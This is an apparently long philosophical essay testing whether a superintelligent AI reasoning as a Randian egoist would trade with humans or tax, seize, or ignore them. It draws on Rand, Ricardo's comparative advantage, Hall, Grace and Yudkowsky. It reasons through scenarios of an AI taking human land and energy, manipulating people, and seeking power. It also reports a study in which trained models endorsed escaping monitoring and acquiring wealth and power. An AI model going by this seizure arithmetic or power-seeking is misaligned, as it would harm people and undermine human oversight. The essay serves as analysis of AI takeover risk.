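# Would a Rational Egoist AI Trade Peacefully with Humans It Vastly Outmatches?

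## Rand's egoism and the case of a far stronger AI

Objectivism is the philosophy of Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American writer who presented it first in novels, especially *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), and later in essays and lectures. Its ethics is a form of egoism, the view that people should act for their own good. Rand argued from self-interest that a rational person deals with others by trade and never initiates force against them. She thought that people benefit from trading and that preying on others ruins a person over a lifetime.

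Rand had human beings in mind, whose abilities differ only within limits. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain, would outdo any person at production, planning and the use of force. Such an AI is still hypothetical, but an egoist one would be a hard test of Rand's conclusion because it would not face the rough balance of power that human egoists live with.

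Academic philosophers have mostly paid Rand little attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), this is partly because she wrote polemically and seldom defended her views against possible objections. Much of the close analysis of her arguments therefore comes from later sympathizers and critics, who disagree about what some of those arguments mean.

### Egoism and self-interest

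Psychological egoism is the view that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. Ethical egoism concerns how people should behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximizes that person's self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what a person ought to do in general, not just morally. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If he really did it for their sake, psychological egoism is false. An ethical egoist can accept that this was his motive and still say he should have acted differently.

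Rand was an ethical and rational egoist. She held that people had acted as their own destroyers through most of history, so she did not think they always pursue their own good.

Any egoist also has to explain what self-interest is. On a desire account, it is getting what one wants. Rand gave an objective account, on which some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. She denied that "whims", her word for desires whose cause a person neither knows nor cares to discover, could guide action. If desire were the standard, she argued, one man's desire to rob would be exactly as valid as another's desire to produce, and people would have no choice but to fight.

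The choice of account matters a great deal for an AI. On a desire account, an AI that wants all the computing hardware in the world has an interest in getting it simply because it wants it. On Rand's account, that desire doesn't settle whether getting the hardware, and getting it by force, would be good for the AI. But if all of someone's preferences favor one outcome and none of them rests on a false belief, it seems implausible that their real welfare lies elsewhere, as an objective account may imply. This objection is stronger for an AI, because training could leave it with settled wants that have little to do with its own survival or with anything a human would recognize as a good life.

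### From life to trade

In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin, Rand (1961) tried to derive egoism from the concept of value. She defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep. It must therefore be valuable to someone and for some purpose, and that someone must face an alternative that action can affect. The basic alternative is existence or nonexistence. Rand held that only living things face it, because an organism dies if it stops sustaining itself, while matter changes form but does not cease to exist. Lesser goals are means to further goals, and this chain must end in a final goal, which for an organism is its own life. Whatever furthers that life is therefore good for the organism, and whatever threatens it is bad.

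The second half of Rand's derivation concerns human beings. Plants and animals pursue their survival automatically, by growth, sensation and perception. People have no instinct for planting a field or building a shelter. They have to work out how to do these things, and they can choose to think or avoid thinking. Reason is therefore the human means of survival, and living by it consists of thinking and productive work. Rand called her standard of value man's survival "qua man" (as a human being), by which she meant survival in the way proper to a rational being over a whole life, not bare physical survival. Each person's own life, judged by that standard, is that person's ultimate value.

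Two features of this derivation matter when the agent is not human. First, it is conditional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Rand explains, she recognized no duty to live and argued only that *if* you choose to live, you must value your long-term survival and the morality it requires. The argument would not apply to an AI that did not care whether it continued to exist.

The second is that Rand's commentators disagree about the final goal. Some take it to be literal survival, some a life proper to a rational being, and some happiness in Aristotle's sense of flourishing. Critics of the first reading point to dictators such as Stalin and Mao, who stayed alive and in power through terror, myth and bribery. If survival is all that counts, whether an AI should use force depends on what it would lose or risk by doing so, and a strong enough AI might reach a different answer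 than a human would. If living rationally is part of the goal itself, force could be bad for the AI even when it is safe and profitable. Defenders of that reading then have to show why force is irrational without relying on the losses and risks it usually brings.

Rand drew two rules about other people from this ethics. The trader principle is that people should deal with one another only by voluntary exchange, giving value for value, with each side judging for itself that it benefits. The non-initiation of force principle is that no one may start using physical force against others, and people may use it only in retaliation against those who started it.

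### The indestructible robot

To make her point about life and value, Rand asked her audience to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can change, damage or destroy. She argued that such a robot could have no values. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be for or against it, and it could have no interests or goals.

The robot in Rand's example is neither alive nor vulnerable, and the argument depends on its invulnerability, so the example does not establish that a machine cannot be an egoist merely because it is not alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the example shows only that an entity beyond all harm cannot have values, and that real robots can break. A damaged robot performs its functions badly or not at all, so some things are good for it and others bad in a straightforward sense. To accommodate this point, Rand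 would have to say that a thing with a function has values set by what it needs to function well, and that the function of living things is to survive.

The objection seems right, and it applies to AI. An AI system runs on hardware that needs electricity, cooling and repair, and people can switch it off, retrain it, delete it or deny it resources. It therefore faces the kind of alternatives that Rand thought values require. But the repaired argument leaves a gap, because an organism's function is to survive, while an AI's function might be anything its makers trained it to do, with survival only a means to that. An AI with copies in many well-defended data centers is also less vulnerable than one on a single machine. The more secure an AI becomes, the closer it comes to Rand's robot, but it would never be completely invulnerable because it would still need energy and materials.

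### What Objectivists have said about AI

An explicit Objectivist statement that a rational AI would trade with people is hard to find. Objectivist writers have mostly denied that an AI could have interests. Someone asked *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand's Immortal Robot?* on the forum of *The Objective Standard*, an Objectivist journal, but nobody replied.

The most direct exchange took place at the 2022 gala of the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organization, which published the transcript as *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel* (2023). An audience member asked why a machine that learns as humans do would not arrive at an ethics that was good for itself and harmful to everyone else. The philosopher Stephen Hicks answered that intelligence is a power, like physical strength, and that a much smarter machine would be good or bad depending on the values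 built into it. The writer Robert Tracinski disagreed. He argued that an AI has no will, needs or motivation, so people should worry about those who build and use it rather than about the machine.

In a short reply from the stage, Hicks treated good values as something that designers have to put into a machine. If Rand's ethics is what reason discovers about the interests of any rational being, one might expect a far more rational machine to discover it too, but Hicks did not make that argument there.

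Other Objectivist statements are closer to Tracinski's. In *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024), Tracinski traced the fear of superintelligence to a mistaken picture of consciousness as data on an internal screen. He argued that if consciousness requires direct and independent contact with the world, a conscious chatbot with its own intelligence is not plausible. The essay *Thinking Machines* likewise denies that symbol manipulation and programming can make a device conscious. In a note in Capitalism Magazine (2023), the economist George Reisman wrote that intelligence belongs to living organisms and that computers, having no senses or limbs, can affect the world only through the people who control them. The Ayn Rand Institute's podcast episode *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as arbitrary fears that belong to science fiction.

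These may be good reasons to doubt that an AI has experiences, but they are weaker reasons to set the question aside, because a system that reliably acts to keep itself running and gather resources would pose the same practical problem for people whether or not it was conscious. Reisman's point about limbs is also dated, since developers now build AI agents that carry out tasks themselves.

In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) report experiments on what happens when a model learns to reason in terms of its own flourishing. They trained language models on three written "constitutions". One described a virtuous agent in the tradition of Aristotle, with autonomy, self-worth and projects of its own, guided by honesty, temperance and justice. Another described a subordinate agent that takes its goals from humans. The third was a generic set of rules for being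 helpful and harmless. In each case a model criticized and revised draft answers in light of the constitution, and the researchers trained on the revisions. They then measured how far the models endorsed, and in simulated tasks acted on, aims such as increasing their own capabilities, escaping constant monitoring and acquiring wealth and power.

The more training a model received toward the virtuous agent, the more of these aims it adopted. The subordinate models adopted the fewest, but users could most easily get them to help with illegal or harmful acts, which the virtuous models were especially good at refusing. Aristotle's ethics differs from Rand's, although she admired him and the flourishing interpretation brings them close. The aims also don't determine how a model would pursue them, since an agent can acquire wealth by selling things or by stealing them. But the experiment makes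 it credible that an AI could behave as if it had a good of its own and wanted independence and resources for the sake of that good. From here on, this report assumes that the AI has interests and pursues them rationally.

### The argument, premise by premise

With that assumption in place, the case for peaceful trade runs as follows:

1. A rational agent acts for its own good.
2. It gains from other rational beings by trading with them, and loses by using force on them.
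3. Humans are such beings.
4. So a rational egoist AI would trade with humans and not prey on them.

Premise 1 has nothing to do with equality. If it is true, it is true of the weak and the strong alike.

Most of the problems are in Premise 2, which claims both that trade brings a gain and that force brings a loss. Trade brings a gain only if humans can offer something on better terms than the AI could get by other means. The claim that force brings a loss usually depends on what the victims can do in response. In the standard egoist argument for keeping promises and respecting others, people who get cheated stop cooperating and may attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism concludes that an egoist has no such reason to cooperate with those who can neither help nor retaliate. A drowning stranger who could never repay a rescue is one example, and humanity facing a superintelligence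 might be another.

Rand gave two further reasons for the claim about force. The first is that looters live off producers and cannot survive without them. This is a strong point against a human thief but a weaker one against an AI that can produce everything for itself. The second is that a person who lives by force has given up the method of survival proper to a rational being. A defender of the argument will probably need this second reason most, because it does not depend on the victim's strength.

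"Such beings" in premise 3 has to mean the kind premise 2 describes, from whom the AI gains by trade and not by force. Humans would still be rational alongside a more rational AI, which makes the premise look safe, and Rand wrote that what matters ethically in productive work is the full use of a person's mind, not the degree of their ability. But she also thought that the two great benefits of living among other people were knowledge and trade, and that only rational, productive and independent people could provide them. Whether humans would count as productive from the AI's point of view depends on how large the gap in ability is.

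The conclusion also has two parts, and one could hold without the other. An AI has four broad options in dealing with humans:

| Option | What the AI does | What humans keep | Does Rand's ban on force permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Exchanges goods or services with them by consent | What they have, plus their gains from exchange | Yes |
| Leave alone | Neither deals with them nor takes from them | What they have | Yes |
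| Tax | Takes a share again and again under threat, and lets them go on producing | Their lives and part of their output | No |
| Seize | Takes what they hold by force, once and for all | Whatever the AI has no use for, perhaps not even their lives | No |

Taxing and seizing are both forms of expropriation, which means taking what others hold or make without consent or payment. If humans had nothing to sell and using force against them still wasn't worthwhile, a rational egoist AI would leave them alone. If trade was profitable but expropriation was more profitable, it would tax or seize. Gains from trade are therefore not enough to show that the AI would trade peacefully, because trade must also be better for it than leaving humans alone, taxing them or seizing what they have.

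Salib and Goldstein (2026) also hope for peaceful trade, but not on Objectivist grounds. In the *Virginia Law Review*, they propose giving AIs legal rights, including the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (suits for wrongful harm). Humans and AIs could then make many small, mutually beneficial deals, and the long-run value of continued trade would make peace the better strategy for both sides. Peace here comes from incentives that the law creates, so it doesn't require the AI to grasp a truth about how rational beings should live. Those incentives last only while someone can enforce the law against the AI, or while the AI still gains more by obeying it.

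## What one rational being gains from another

### The trader principle

In the 1961 lecture later published as "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand called trade the only rational ethical principle for all human relationships and equated it with justice. In her account, a trader earns what he gets and neither gives nor takes the undeserved. He treats other people as "independent equals", not as masters or slaves. He expects payment for his achievements but not for his failures, and he doesn't shift the burden of his failures to others or take on the burden of theirs.

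Rand seems to mean that two traders are "equals" when neither has a claim on the other's life or work, so either can refuse a deal. She can't have meant equal ability, because the heroes of her novels employ people much less able than they are. An AI and a human could therefore be equals however far apart their abilities were, as long as the AI let the human refuse a deal.

The trader principle also requires each side to judge for itself whether it benefits, and this condition is harder to satisfy. Rand argued in *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests* (1962) that a trader counts on other people's ability to recognize the value of his work, and that a trade on any other basis is a con game or a fraud. A superintelligence could probably talk most people into almost any terms, perhaps without lying, by choosing which true things to mention. To trade as Rand required, it would have to hold back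 some of its persuasive power or help people understand what they were agreeing to. Rand thought that appealing to people's irrationality was suicidal because success depends on dealing with those who are rational. That is sensible advice for a human, who can't predict what irrational people will do, but an AI that could predict them would face less risk in exploiting their irrationality.

Rand applied the trader principle to feelings as well as goods. She held that love, friendship, respect and admiration are responses to another person's virtues, given in exchange for the pleasure those virtues bring. In a passage from *Atlas Shrugged* quoted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Trader Principle*, the hero describes traders as dealing "both in matter and in spirit".

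### Knowledge and the division of labor

Rand's "two great values" of social life are knowledge and trade. There is far more to know than anyone could learn in one lifetime, but each generation passes on what it has learned, so everyone benefits from discoveries they could never have made alone. Trade makes a division of labor possible. People specialize, become better at their own work and exchange the results, so they all get more for their effort than they would on a desert island or a self-sufficient farm.

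People benefit from a division of labor and a growing store of knowledge because each person has one body, a few decades and time to master perhaps one or two trades. An AI could run many copies of itself, give each a different specialty and let them share what they learned. It would then have both benefits without any humans taking part.

Rand meant her limit on who can provide these benefits to exclude parasites, looters and thugs, who could support themselves but choose not to. Yet if the test is what someone offers others, an honest and hardworking person could also fail it through lack of ability. This seldom happens among humans, because almost anyone who works can produce something that somebody else wants, but every human could fail the test if the other party were a superintelligence.

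### The pyramid of ability

Rand came closer to this problem in *Atlas Shrugged*. Its hero, the inventor John Galt, leads a strike of the world's ablest people and explains it in a radio speech. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Pyramid of Ability* contains the part about what the able and the less able give each other. Galt says that much of a modern factory worker's pay comes from the work of the industrialist who built the factory, the investor who risked savings on it, the engineer who designed the machines and the scientist who discovered the laws behind them. A medieval blacksmith needed days to make one iron bar, while a worker at the steel mill of the industrialist Hank Rearden makes tons of rail in a day. According to Galt, the worker's muscles alone would earn him only the blacksmith's standard of living, and the rest is a gift from Rearden.

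Galt then argues more generally that an inventor, however rich he becomes, receives only a small part of the value he created, while the janitor in his factory is paid enormously for the mental effort his job takes. In his view, the man at the top of the pyramid contributes the most to everyone below him and gets only his material payment, but the man at the bottom, who would starve if left to himself, "contributes nothing to those above him".

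If that last claim is literally true, the most able have nothing to gain from dealing with the least able. A superintelligence would be at the top of the pyramid, with every human far below it.

The most able people in the novel do break off relations. In *This Is John Galt Speaking*, Rand (1957) has Galt tell the public, "You have nothing to offer us. We do not need you." He is addressing a society that has lived off the strikers and condemned them for it, so he isn't dismissing every honest worker. The strikers take nothing when they leave, but the economy collapses without them. An AI that followed their example would peacefully leave humans alone, but people who had come to depend on it for food, medicine and power could suffer terribly.

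Galt is better read as denying only that people at the bottom of the pyramid make an *intellectual* contribution to those at the top. He says that the man at the top gets no intellectual bonus "to add to the value of his time", but also that he gets paid. That payment is a real gain, because money buys goods and services that other people produce. This reading also fits Rand's lecture, where the division of labor benefits everyone who takes part. A janitor who cleans a laboratory gives the inventor another hour to invent. Reisman, in *How Economic Inequality Is Essential for Successful Economic Competition*, makes a similar point about Bill Gates, who might clean faster than any janitor but whose time is far too valuable to spend on cleaning.

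This seems to be what Rand needed to say, and it works well for human inventors, who can't clean and invent at the same time. It is less reassuring about an AI that could have a cheap machine clean while it did everything else.

Philosophers sympathetic to Rand disagree about whether the pyramid describes real businesses. Roderick Long, in Cato Unbound's *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (2010), wrote that offices resemble the comic strip *Dilbert* more than Rand's pyramid. He argued that the people at the top depend to a considerable extent on the people at the bottom, because managers often know less about a job than the people doing it, and work gets done because employees find ways around the managers' rules.

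Neera Badhwar replied in Cato Unbound's *The Pyramid of Ability* that Long's evidence shows only that ordinary workers aren't dull. Carpenters and plumbers know more about their own work than the owner does, but the owner knows more about running the business. In her experience, a few people in every field, from science to sport, benefit others much more than others benefit them. The economist Bryan Caplan also sided with Rand in *Pyramid Power*, asking why firms would pay large salaries to managers who add nothing and citing evidence that intelligence tests predict job performance.

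Badhwar probably has the stronger argument about humans, but her version of the pyramid is milder than Galt's. Even if the ablest give more than they receive, they still receive something, and that is enough for trade. Long's picture would be more helpful to humans if it applied to AI, because in it the people at the top depend on what only the people at the bottom know. But managers lack that knowledge because they can't watch every workbench, whereas an AI with sensors throughout a factory could. If it also ran the machines, it would be doing the work itself.

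### Whether rational interests conflict

Even if humans had something to sell, an AI might want other things that it could get only at their expense. Rand held that "there are no conflicts of interests among rational men". In a 1962 essay, she defended this principle using the case of two men who apply for the same job. Only one can have it, so one man's gain looks like the other's loss.

Rand answered that this description leaves out reality, context, responsibility and effort. Under "reality", she argued that wanting the job doesn't show that a man deserves it or that getting it would be good for him. "Context" means judging one's interests over a whole lifetime and together with the means of achieving them. Both men need businesses that can offer jobs, and a business that could never find more than one applicant would have to close, so the competition is in the interest of even the man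 who loses. "Responsibility" means that neither man may ignore these conditions and just insist on having the job. Under "effort", Rand argued that people have to produce jobs and wealth, which don't exist in a fixed quantity. If the employer chose rationally, the winner earned the job and the loser gave up nothing that was his. She limited all this to rational people in a free society.

The appeal to context is open to an objection that Caplan raised on Econlib (2011) against a related argument, that you should respect other people's rights because you benefit from living in a society that respects rights. Caplan compared this to telling someone to stay seated at a concert because he benefits when the audience stays seated. Similarly, both applicants may gain from living among competing businesses, but the loser might still have gained more by cheating than by accepting defeat. The objection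 is stronger for a very powerful AI, which would have less to fear if other people stopped following the rules.

Badhwar also rejected the doctrine, in the discussion that makes up Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. She described two equally good candidates for a job, one of whom loses and spends several years in an awful job instead. She thought it made no sense to tell this person that there had never been a conflict. Long replied that Rand meant something narrower, and he ranked the possible outcomes from the point of view of either candidate:

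1. I get the job by moral means.
2. The other person gets it by moral means.
3. The other person gets it by immoral means.
4. I get it by immoral means.

Long accepted that each candidate prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, so that their interests differ in an ordinary sense, but he denied that it could ever be in a candidate's interest to win by immoral means. The Atlas Society's *How Can One Create a Harmony of Interests Among People* similarly accepts that reasonable and free people have conflicts, such as that between Olympic athletes who want the same gold medal, but not fundamental ones. Badhwar largely agreed with the narrower claim, though she doubted that it was all Rand meant.

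Long's version is easier to defend, but it supports the argument about AI much less. If an AI wants a valley where people live, Long's ranking implies that taking it by force would be worse for the AI than never having it. Someone worried about AI would ask Rand to prove exactly that ranking. Long derives it from his view that acting morally is part of living well, and he admitted that a full harmony of interests needs more argument than Rand gave.

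### Land, energy and matter

Rand's point about effort is the part of her doctrine that might hold regardless of one's moral views. If people create wealth rather than merely divide it up, one party can grow rich without making anyone else poorer.

Defenders of capitalism have extended this idea to natural resources. Reisman's *Natural Resources and the Environment* (2010) starts from the fact that the entire earth consists of solidly packed chemical elements. Minerals become resources only when somebody discovers a use for them and a way to reach them. The Atlas Society's *Mining Nature's Ultimate Resource* quotes the economist Murray Rothbard's example of petroleum, which was worthless before people had cars and modern machinery. In a passage on Econlib (2003), Reisman argues that the usable supply can keep increasing as people gain knowledge of nature and physical power over it. A writer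 for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) concluded that the limit on resources is the mass of the whole earth and is therefore "utterly irrelevant to human action."

This is a strong answer to people who expect the world to run out of copper. But the limit is irrelevant only to someone who can use no more than a tiny fraction of the earth, and Reisman himself argues that knowledge and power enlarge that fraction. An AI with vastly more of both could enlarge it until the limit mattered. If its energy use doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Some things would run short long before the earth's mass did. Sunlight is one of them, because nobody can produce more of it and light that falls on a solar panel can't also grow wheat.

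Rand gave some reason to think that a rational egoist might want that much. The philosopher Darryl Wright (2019), in *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand’s Philosophy*, quotes her answer to someone who asked why a wealthy entrepreneur should go on working. She replied that self-interest lies in production, not consumption, and that a person finds happiness in achieving "greater and greater control over reality". A person can consume only so much, but this kind of ambition has no natural limit. An AI, unlike a human, might pursue it indefinitely. It could achieve some things, such as proving theorems, with modest resources, but even there more computing power would usually help.

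An AI with such ambitions could be dangerous without being hostile to people. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

Rand would probably have answered that the land belongs to the people who live on it and that a rational being doesn't desire the unearned. The AI could buy the land or look elsewhere, since she also held that a rational man regards no particular thing as irreplaceable. Space contains plenty of matter and energy, and a patient AI might well go there. But the job example no longer helps her, because the losing applicant never had the job, while the people in the valley already have their land and might die without it. Rand needs her theory of property rights to explain why the AI wouldn't take that land. The observation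 that wealth has to be produced isn't enough.

### What humans could still offer

An AI that surpasses people at every task might still want some of what they know. It could already have read much of human knowledge in books and records, and no one could sell it the same discovery twice. But people also know many things they have never written down, such as how to get an old machine working, what happened in their families, or how they would react to a proposal. The AI could learn much of this by watching, and facts about what humans like would be useful to it only if it already had some interest in dealing with them.

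People might be more valuable as independent critics. If every copy of an AI had the same blind spot, a mind with a different history might notice a mistake they all missed. Frightened people would tell the AI whatever seemed safest, so it would have a reason to leave its critics free. That reason might not last, because the AI could build other AIs with different designs to check its work, and they might be better at it than people are.

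An AI would gain the most from the division of labor at the beginning. Until robots could do all the physical work, it would need people to run power stations, build chip factories and repair machines. People would also own land, mines and buildings that it could rent, although a stronger party could take them.

Later, trade would depend on whether humans could do any work worth the trouble of hiring them. Doubters often say that humans don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this analogy is broadly wrong. Ants could do work that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can hire them because nobody can explain the job to them. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they wouldn't have that problem.

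Grace's argument shows that an enormous gap in intelligence doesn't rule out trade. But ants would be useful because they are tiny and need very little food, and human engineers can't yet build anything comparable. An advanced AI could probably build a machine of whatever size a job required. Humans are large and slow by comparison, and they need food, housing and sleep. The AI would also have to explain tasks to them and check the results. The theory of comparative advantage suggests that a low enough wage might make up for their lower productivity, but even a very low wage wouldn't help if supervising the work took more of the AI's resources than doing it.

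An AI could take labor and land by force, but not admiration or friendship. On Rand's account, admiration is a response to virtues, so applause obtained by threats wouldn't count. This would matter to the AI only if it cared about being admired, and its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would. It might also care who admired it. Rand wrote that only a brute or an altruist would think it makes no selfish difference whether one deals with a genius or a fool, and the AI might consider people who couldn't follow its best work poor judges.

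Rand didn't rank people morally by their ability. The Atlas Society's *Myth Ayn Rand Was an Elitist* points out that Rearden and the railroad executive Dagny Taggart, the business heroes of *Atlas Shrugged*, and their employees respect each other. An AI could likewise respect an honest and thoughtful person and enjoy their company. It would then have a selfish reason to protect its friends, since Rand held that the people one loves are irreplaceable. That reason might extend to its friends' families and to others they cared about, but it would be much weaker for billions of strangers.

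If humans had nothing to trade, they would be like people in Rand's ideal society who can't work and must rely on voluntary charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw such help as an expression of the goodwill that normal people feel toward other creatures able to value things. Her associate Nathaniel Branden traced this goodwill to a sense of kinship with one's own species, which an AI would not share with humans. The AI might still feel some kinship with them as beings that have values, but Rand didn't think anyone had a duty to be charitable.

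## Comparative advantage and what it leaves out

An AI that was better than humans at every task might still gain by trading with them because of comparative advantage, an idea the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* retells his example, in which Portugal needs 170 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and England needs 220. Both countries can still gain if each specializes in one product and imports the other.

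Opportunity cost determines who should make what. It is what a party gives up by using its time one way instead of another. Reisman illustrates this with Bill Gates and the janitor, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses a master weaver who leaves the winding of bobbins to a slower apprentice. An AI might hire humans for the same reason.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI and a human both want machine parts and meals. (An AI doesn't eat, but meals can stand for anything it wants that humans make relatively well.)

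| | Parts in an hour | Or meals in an hour | What one meal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 parts |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a part |

The AI is a hundred times better at making parts and twenty-five times better at cooking. But it gives up 2 parts for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a part, so the human has the comparative advantage in cooking. Both benefit if the AI gives the human between half a part and 2 parts for each meal.

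If they agree on one part per meal, the human can cook for an hour and trade two meals for two parts, instead of spending that hour making only one part. Cooking those meals itself would have taken the AI as long as making four parts, so it saves two parts by trading.

The size of the gap doesn't change this result. If the AI became a thousand times better at both jobs, it would still give up 2 parts per meal, and the deal would still save it 2 parts. The gain would vanish only if the AI and the human had the same opportunity costs. An AI that could make 100 parts or 200 meals in an hour would give up half a part per meal, just like the human, and neither would have a reason to trade. If it could make 400 meals, trade would produce a gain again, but now the human would sell parts and buy meals.

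### Time, upkeep and land

The example assumes that making a deal takes no time. The AI makes a part every 36 seconds, so saving 2 parts saves it 72 seconds. If it takes longer than that to find the human, explain the order and check the meals, the AI does better to cook the meals itself. Even if it bargained the human down to half a part per meal, the least the human would accept, that limit would rise only to 108 seconds.

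The size of the gap does matter here. An AI ten times as productive at both jobs could make 2 parts in 7.2 seconds, but the human would not listen or cook any faster than before. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. It adds that human work might waste the resources it uses. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon saved more patients, or have a human drive a delivery van if AIs drove more safely. In the worked example, if the cook burned ingredients worth more than 2 parts, the AI would lose more than it saved.

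Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the human can earn enough to live on. The AI would never pay more than 2 parts for a meal, because it can make one itself at that cost, so a human who makes two meals an hour can earn at most 4 parts. If food, shelter and energy cost the human 5 parts for every hour worked, those wages won't keep the human alive. Trade still leaves both sides better off than no trade, as the theory predicts, but it only delays the human's starvation.

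Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labor goes on existing. A horse could always pull something, but its work didn't always cover the price of its hay. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks hay was the lesser problem, since calories were getting cheaper. Horses also needed stables on urban land and a great deal of human care, and people found more profitable uses for that land and labor.

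People have some advantages over horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialize and trade, though it concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed. People can also own property. As long as the AIs respected that property, someone with a farm could eat what it grew even if wages fell, and someone with shares in a power company could live on the dividends. The people in danger would then be those who had only their labor to sell and had to bid against AIs for land and energy.

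The largest omission is that the AI could take the human's resources instead of trading. Suppose the AI could make 10 parts an hour with the land and energy that keep the human alive. Trade saves it 2 parts an hour, or 3 at the lowest price the human would accept. The AI would therefore gain more by taking the land and energy, before counting any losses from a fight.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with a much wider gap. A human uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human trades one video for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used to make one. The post concludes that the AI might try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand. The energy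 is worth a thousand times what the AI gains from the trade, so the post's figures support a threshold closer to one in a thousand, which is still very low. This assumes that the AI would lose only the trade if the attempt failed.

None of this refutes Ricardo's theorem, which shows that trading is at least as good for both sides as being left alone. But the theorem does not compare trading with taking by force. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the parties in Ricardo's model own themselves and can refuse to trade. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese might have gained nothing. An AI that enslaved people could likewise use comparative advantage to decide which jobs to give them.

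Ricardo's theorem implies that an AI does better by trading with humans than by leaving them alone, provided that dealing with them takes few enough resources. It doesn't compare trade with the AI's other two options, taxing humans or seizing what they have. An Objectivist also can't use the theorem to give the AI a reason to accept the trader principle, because the theorem assumes from the start that both parties are free to refuse a deal, as Rand's traders are.

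### Hall's case for peaceful AIs

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall used comparative advantage to argue that humans could live safely alongside much more capable AIs. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall imagines a skilled worker who can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour and a neighbor, Joe, who can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and they swap twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys. To end up with the same goods alone, the skilled worker would have needed an extra half hour and Joe an extra four hours. Hall concludes that even if AIs become much more productive than people, AIs will still benefit from trading with them.

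Hall also argues that intelligent beings see that honesty pays in the long run, and that an AI with an unlimited lifetime would have forever to face the consequences of a crime. But Hall admits that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, and that such disparities could remove the pressure to return favors. This worry was about differences among AIs, but it applies at least as strongly to the gap between AIs and humans.

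The neighbor example also shows how unequal the gains from trade can be. Joe saves four hours and the skilled worker saves thirty minutes, although the skilled worker is only four to eight times as productive. This gives Joe an excellent reason to keep the peace, but the skilled worker, who gains less, is the one who would be tempted to break it.

In a later essay, *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), Hall argued that an AI would do better to specialize and trade than to improve itself alone. Hall estimated that 30,000 people were working on the science of the mind, so one AI of human ability would add almost nothing to their progress. Hall suggested that it instead take a job, such as accounting, and spend its salary on better hardware each year. It might become good enough to design its own chips, but by then the chip companies would have improved as well. This is a good argument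 for trading with someone, but the AI's best suppliers might be other AIs.

According to prhodes's Alignment Forum wiki entry *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall's "Engineering Utopia" (2008) predicts that the first AIs will be few and will buy from humans what they can't make. As AIs grow in number and knowledge, they will probably come to trade only with one another. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to keep the peace while it still needed people. It would have less reason to later, particularly if it could use the resources people live on to build AI trading partners to replace them.

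Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could trade with a superintelligence for the sunlight they need. They would have to turn the light into something the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light, and he thinks it would be odd if they could. He is responding to optimists who argue that a superintelligence would leave the earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so for an AI that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the earth would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, and wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie, even one he wanted, if he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere.

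That seems right for an AI that cares only about what it can produce. But the sum is small, so any other reason to spare humans, even a slight liking for them or a slight fear of the trouble they could cause, would only have to outweigh a tiny loss.

### Ants and the ability to make a deal

Katja Grace's essay on trading with ants blames the absence of such trade on the lack of a common language, and roughly estimates what ants could earn. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Such trade would need very little language. Both sides would gain if people could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden. Similarly, an AI whose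 thoughts no human could follow could still tell people what it wanted done and what it would pay.

But a stronger party that can make a deal won't necessarily choose to. Grace's example of a useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is an order backed by a threat. Under Rand's definition, obeying it would not be a trade. Communication makes threats easier as well as offers, because nobody can threaten a creature that doesn't understand. People own dogs and horses even though they can tell these animals what to do and reward them for doing it.

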